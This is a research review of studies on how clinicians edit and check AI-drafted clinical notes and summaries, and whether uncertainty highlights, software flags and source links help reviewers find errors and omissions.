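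*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes. Of these edits, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, and 27% involved medications. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a plausible dose of the epilepsy drug. Many other edits added detail or tailored the note to the clinician's specialty, so an edit doesn't always mean the draft was wrong.

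Clinicians also made some drafts less certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the dictation researchers, compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*. Where clinicians reworded text, they added words such as "likely" or "may" to 4,803 sections that had none, and removed all such words from 3,135. The most common swap was "possibly" for "likely". This suggests that drafts are somewhat too definite for clinicians, but the edits concern doubt about the patient's condition. Clinicians can't restore doubt about a misheard word unless they know the recognizer had low confidence in it.

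In Taylor's pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited. That doesn't prove they reviewed carelessly, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. That variation may partly reflect both how well the scribe suited each physician's work and how closely each one read the drafts.

### Readers who never open the record

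A clinician who reviews an ambient draft was present at the visit. Physicians in Taylor's pilot rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, when they could probably still remember much of it. But someone who opens a summary of a long record usually wants to avoid reading the whole record, and checking each statement against it would take up the time the summary was meant to save.

Studies have found that generated summaries are of reasonable quality, but in most of these studies the reviewers had agreed to look for problems. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. The generated summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the generated summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an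 Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays and changed less of the generated text (31.5%) than of the physician-written text (44.8%).

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries built into their record system. Most of the feedback was positive. Among the inaccuracies they reported, missing information was more common than invented information. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". A reader could quickly find this error by checking the record, but would have no reason to check if they trusted the summary.

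### Which way the dictation results mislead

The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% overstates what a clinician can do alone, because transcriptionists did most of the correcting. A scribe's note or a chart summary usually doesn't go through a transcriptionist, so the physicians' own review is the closer comparison. That review roughly halved the number of notes with a significant error, but even this may overstate what clinicians would catch in generated text, because the physicians had dictated the notes themselves.

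Participants in the experiments on confidence marks also had advantages that readers of summaries lack. They had either just spoken the correct text or could hear the recording. The marks came from scores tied to particular sounds, and most of the errors were words that participants could see in the text. If marks produced no overall gain under those conditions, marks based only on next-word probability are unlikely to do better in a long summary.

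Software that checks text against its source can work better on generated summaries than the dictation results suggest, because the source of a chart summary is already text, while a speech recognizer has no correct transcript to compare its output with. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Chung and colleagues (2026) in which the best AI checker, given the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. A mark based on such a check would reflect whether the record supports a statement, not how predictable its wording is. The same method can compare an ambient scribe's note with the transcript, but it can't find words that were transcribed incorrectly.

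Omissions may also be easier for software to find in summaries than in transcripts, because a fact missing from a summary is still in the transcript. Just asking a model to look for problems doesn't work well. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one flaw. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method needed recalibration before it worked on notes from real products, so a hospital would have to test it on its own notes first.

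## Tests of uncertainty highlighting in machine-written text

Experiments on machine-written text show only part of the pattern seen in dictation. People usually act more often on marked passages, and the finished text is often no better, but there is little sign that they miss more unmarked errors. The clearest gain came in an experiment where people could check a marked number simply by asking the software again. In the most direct test with clinicians, flags drew attention to facts missing from generated summaries, but the edited summaries appeared no more complete.

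### Flags on clinical summaries

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe software that checks a generated summary against its source and flags sentences in both. A red flag marks a summary sentence that the source may not support, and a blue flag marks a source sentence that looks important but seems to be missing from the summary.

The flags are based on a second language model's ratings, not on the summarizer's own word probabilities. The second model rates every sentence five times. It rates a summary sentence as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average is the sentence's support score. A source sentence gets one average for importance and another for how likely it is to be missing from the summary, and the software flags it only if both are high enough.

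To set the threshold for red flags, the team used documents in which GPT-5, a stronger language model, had already labelled the errors. The software picks the threshold that produces the fewest flags while satisfying this condition:

(documents with an unflagged error + 1) / (labelled documents + 1) ≤ target

In the main tests, the target risk of a document containing an unflagged error was 0.15. With 350 labelled documents, up to 51 could contain such an error, since (51 + 1)/(350 + 1) is just under 0.15. This limits the average risk for new documents of the same kind, not the risk for any particular note, and the limit depends on the accuracy of GPT-5's labels.

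Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents, which were either doctor-patient conversations or hospital records. The software showed its flags for about half of the documents, chosen at random. For each document, the clinicians highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out, then edited the summary.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
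| Omissions the clinician highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The paper's main result is the rise to 79.0%, but this counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The rise in what clinicians highlighted themselves is a better measure of their performance, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). That rise was 13 percentage points for two of the clinicians and one point for the third.

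The flags don't seem to have improved the edited summaries. In GPT-5's relabelling of 70 of them, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 points both with and without flags. This evidence is weak because no clinician scored the final text, but the result resembles that of Kuhn's dictation experiment, in which marks changed what people edited without improving the transcript.

The red flags can't explain the higher correction rate for unsupported sentences either. Clinicians edited 51% of the unsupported sentences that were flagged and 58% of those that weren't. With an overall rate of 56%, these figures imply that the flags covered only about 30% of unsupported sentences, though rounding makes this estimate very rough. The study used an earlier version of the software. In a separate test, the current version flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences (88%) that clinicians had identified,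 but the team had used most of the test documents to set the thresholds.

GPT-5's labels are another source of uncertainty. In one example the paper prints in full, GPT-5 labelled "Monitor blood pressure and report any changes to the physician" as unsupported, but accepted a very similar sentence about monitoring the patient's condition. It also accepted a plan to schedule a follow-up appointment, which the doctor doesn't appear to mention in the conversation. Some flags the paper counts as false alarms may therefore be correct.

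More studies have examined drafted replies to patients' messages, but most address other questions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, which often measured message length and how much clinicians changed the text. In live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. As with edits to ambient notes, these measures don't show which errors clinicians missed.

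### Marks based on word probability

Two experiments outside medicine marked text according to the probability that the language model gave each token, and they had opposite results.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 online workers to use a search tool built on GPT-3 to find which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. A second saw numbers in red if the model had given those numbers a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green.

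The third and last comparison was designed to produce a wrong answer with low confidence. Of the people who saw plain answers, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who did not see them.

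The experiment's design favoured the marks. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in the last comparison, so a second query would usually return the correct numbers. They also chose a question on which the model tended to be wrong and unsure. The result is good evidence that people respond to an accurate warning when checking is easy. It doesn't show how people would treat a wrong number that had no mark or appeared in green.

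*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlights based on a model's token probabilities with highlights based on predicted human edits. Thirty programmers at a large technology company corrected Python code written by Codex, an OpenAI model. They each had three tasks, with ten minutes at most per task. One task had no highlights, one highlighted tokens with a probability below about 0.69, and one highlighted tokens that people were likely to edit.

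The researchers predicted edits by having six other programmers correct each piece of code beforehand, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
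| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Probability highlights had no clear benefit over plain code. Programmers worked faster with highlights of predicted edits than with probability highlights (p = 0.003), and possibly faster than with no highlights (p = 0.066). The time limit may have hidden part of the difference, because 70% of programmers ran out of time with no highlights or with probability highlights, compared with 44% with predicted edits. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

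The probability highlights failed because they often marked correct words such as "class" and "if", or new names for which the model had many acceptable choices. They also missed an extra "0" in the output of one task, the only mistake there that mattered for the tests. The predicted edits marked only that character.

A word can get a low probability because there are several correct ways to write the same thing, as with "hypertension". A car's cargo space has one correct value and few ways to write it, so a low probability there is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact. If so, probability marks might work better on doses, dates and test results in a clinical summary than on diagnoses or descriptions, though neither experiment tested this.

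The predicted edits were close to a best case, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A hospital could train a similar model on clinicians' past edits to generated notes. But many of those edits don't correct errors, so the model would also mark many accurate sentences.

### Accurate marks and the finished text

Even marks made by people may not improve the result. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Each translator used one of four screens:

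- no highlights
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
- highlights from a model trained on errors that people had labelled
- highlights based on the translation software's own uncertainty, which the researchers measured by running it ten times with random parts of the network switched off and comparing the word probabilities

Other professionals then counted the errors left in a sample of the texts. The table gives the average number of major errors for the three translators in each group:

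| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 39 |
| No highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 6 | 32 |
| Trained model | 28 | 30 |
| Software's own uncertainty | 42 | 18 |

No kind of highlight did better than the plain screen in both languages. Highlights based on earlier translators' changes had the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch. With only three people in each group, differences between individual translators could explain much of this, so the higher error counts aren't good evidence that highlights caused errors. The results also don't support an overall improvement.

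Italian translators also edited more with highlights, changing 12% to 16% of the text compared with 5% without them, while Dutch translators edited less, changing 9% to 11% compared with 14%. More editing didn't reliably mean fewer errors. The Italian group that saw highlights based on the software's uncertainty changed more than twice as much text as the group with no highlights, but left more than twice as many major errors.

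The results were better for 13 serious errors the researchers had planted, such as a missing negation or two swapped numbers. Translators corrected 44% of these without highlights and 60% to 63% with them, depending on the kind of highlight. Yet most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. In Vertanen and Kristensson's dictation experiment, by contrast, people liked the marks more than their results justified.

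### Marked and unmarked errors

The published figures from three of these studies make it possible to look separately at marked and unmarked text. The first row of the table repeats the 2008 dictation result for comparison:

| Study and outcome | Marked text: without → with marks | Unmarked text: without → with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Vertanen and Kristensson: errors found | 81% → 92% | 82% → 71% |
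| Sarti and colleagues: planted errors corrected | 61% → 78% | 39% → 36% |
| Bedi and colleagues: omissions highlighted | about 50% → 67% | about 50% → 52% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues: tokens edited | 47% → 65% | 13% → 13% |

In each study, people acted more often on marked text. The drop on unmarked text in the 2008 study was uncertain, and none of the three newer studies shows one as large.

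The translation row covers only the trained model, because the software's own uncertainty marked every planted error, leaving no unmarked errors for comparison. The trained model marked six errors in both languages and three in neither. Six translators worked on each screen, so they had 36 chances to correct the marked errors and 18 to correct the unmarked ones. If the true effects were a gain of 17 points and a loss of 3, marks would need to cover only about 14% of errors to break even, and the model covered about 62% of the planted ones.

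That threshold is fragile because it rests on only three unmarked errors. One was an added phrase, which all six translators corrected when nothing was highlighted but only three corrected when other words were highlighted. Translators corrected the other two errors slightly more often with highlights. Only the first result fits the idea that people neglect unmarked text.

In the clinical study, the flags covered 56.7% of the omissions. Clinicians highlighted 60.3% of all omissions. Unflagged omissions accounted for 22.3 percentage points of that, and flagged ones for the other 38.0. These figures imply that clinicians highlighted about 67% of the flagged omissions (38.0/56.7) and 52% of the unflagged ones (22.3/43.3).

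The comparison figure of 50% covers all omissions, because the study doesn't show which ones the software would have flagged in the unflagged documents. If flagged omissions are easier to notice than unflagged ones, the true baseline for unflagged omissions is below 50%, and clinicians did not neglect them. Some neglect is possible if flagged omissions are harder to notice. The first case seems more likely, because the software flagged sentences it rated as important.

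The figures for code need a similar correction. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that programmers left 87% of unhighlighted tokens unchanged when highlights marked predicted edits, but only 79% of all tokens unchanged when there were no highlights. The 79% includes the tokens that most needed editing. Without those, programmers who saw no highlights would also have left about 87% unchanged, so the gap isn't evidence that highlighting made them neglect the other tokens. Edits are also a poor measure of errors caught, because rewriting a line changes many correct tokens.

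Differences between the tasks may explain why there was less neglect than in the 2008 experiment, whose participants only had to spot wrong words in a short paragraph. The clinicians had to read the source to look for missing facts, the programmers could run tests on the whole program, and professional translators normally compare every sentence with the original. None of these experiments tested clinicians who use a summary to avoid reading the record.

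### How many marks a reader can use

Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes indicates roughly how many marks an unselective checker would produce. Their models proposed 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes, about 24 per note, but only 618 remained after checking, about one per note. Some of the proposals may have been duplicates, but a screen that showed every one would still have made the errors that matter hard to find.

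CARE's red flags are much more selective. In tests on five collections of documents, they covered 8% to 24% of all summary sentences and 83% to 95% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported. Based on the published error rates, roughly a fifth to a half of the flagged sentences were unsupported. This precision is similar to or lower than that of current speech recognizers' marks, but the recall is far higher.

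The blue flags are harder to use. To catch enough omissions, the software had to flag about 29% of the sentences in doctor–patient conversations and 62% to 66% of those in hospital records. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it flagged an average of 236 of the 358 sentences in the source, so a clinician who checked every flag would have read about two-thirds of the record.

*OmitEHR* (2026) describes one alternative, a system that lists possible omissions in ranked order. Two clinicians independently judged its top ten suggestions for each of 25 generated summaries of hospital stays. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. For a comparison system based on GPT-5-mini, the figures were 3.3 and 0.7. Ten suggestions are manageable, but the test didn't measure whether clinicians find more omissions with the list than without it. The gap between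 5.6 and 2.8 also shows that the two clinicians often disagreed about what a summary should have included.

Highlighting every error doesn't guarantee correction either. Highlights based on the translation software's uncertainty marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators still left 40% of them uncorrected. These highlights covered 16% to 20% of the text, and translators changed only a fifth to a quarter of the highlighted text. Some translators told Sarti and colleagues that, because some errors weren't highlighted, they were "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". That is a sensible response to unreliable highlights, and it may also be why they left so few of the unhighlighted errors uncorrected.

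### Checking a marked claim

A highlight is more useful when the reader can quickly check whether the marked text is correct. The car shoppers only had to type another query to check. Programmers could run the code, though some complained that a highlight didn't show them whether to delete a word, add one or rewrite the line.

The translators' speed also seems to have depended on how hard the marked problems were to check. Two-thirds of those who had used highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts than they later were without them, some taking up to twice as long. The same share were faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a marked medical term may require a long search, while an awkward phrase is quick to fix. Clinical summaries are more like the biomedical texts, so highlights could well slow a careful reader.

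Links to the source can shorten each check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 drafts, each shown with the charts its text was based on. They found the charts helpful for locating information and changed only about 8% of the content. But they didn't report saving significant time, because they were responsible for the report and still had to check all of it.

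Source links make any sentence easier to check, and uncertainty marks suggest which sentences to check first. Links alone don't set that priority, and readers may not check a marked sentence if they have to search the record for its source. A maker's description can show that a product has either feature, but only an independent test can show whether clinicians open the links and correct more errors.

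Links from a summary also don't help readers find omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* recommends giving physicians access to the source data so they can verify summaries. It also advises them to use a generated summary as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the record.
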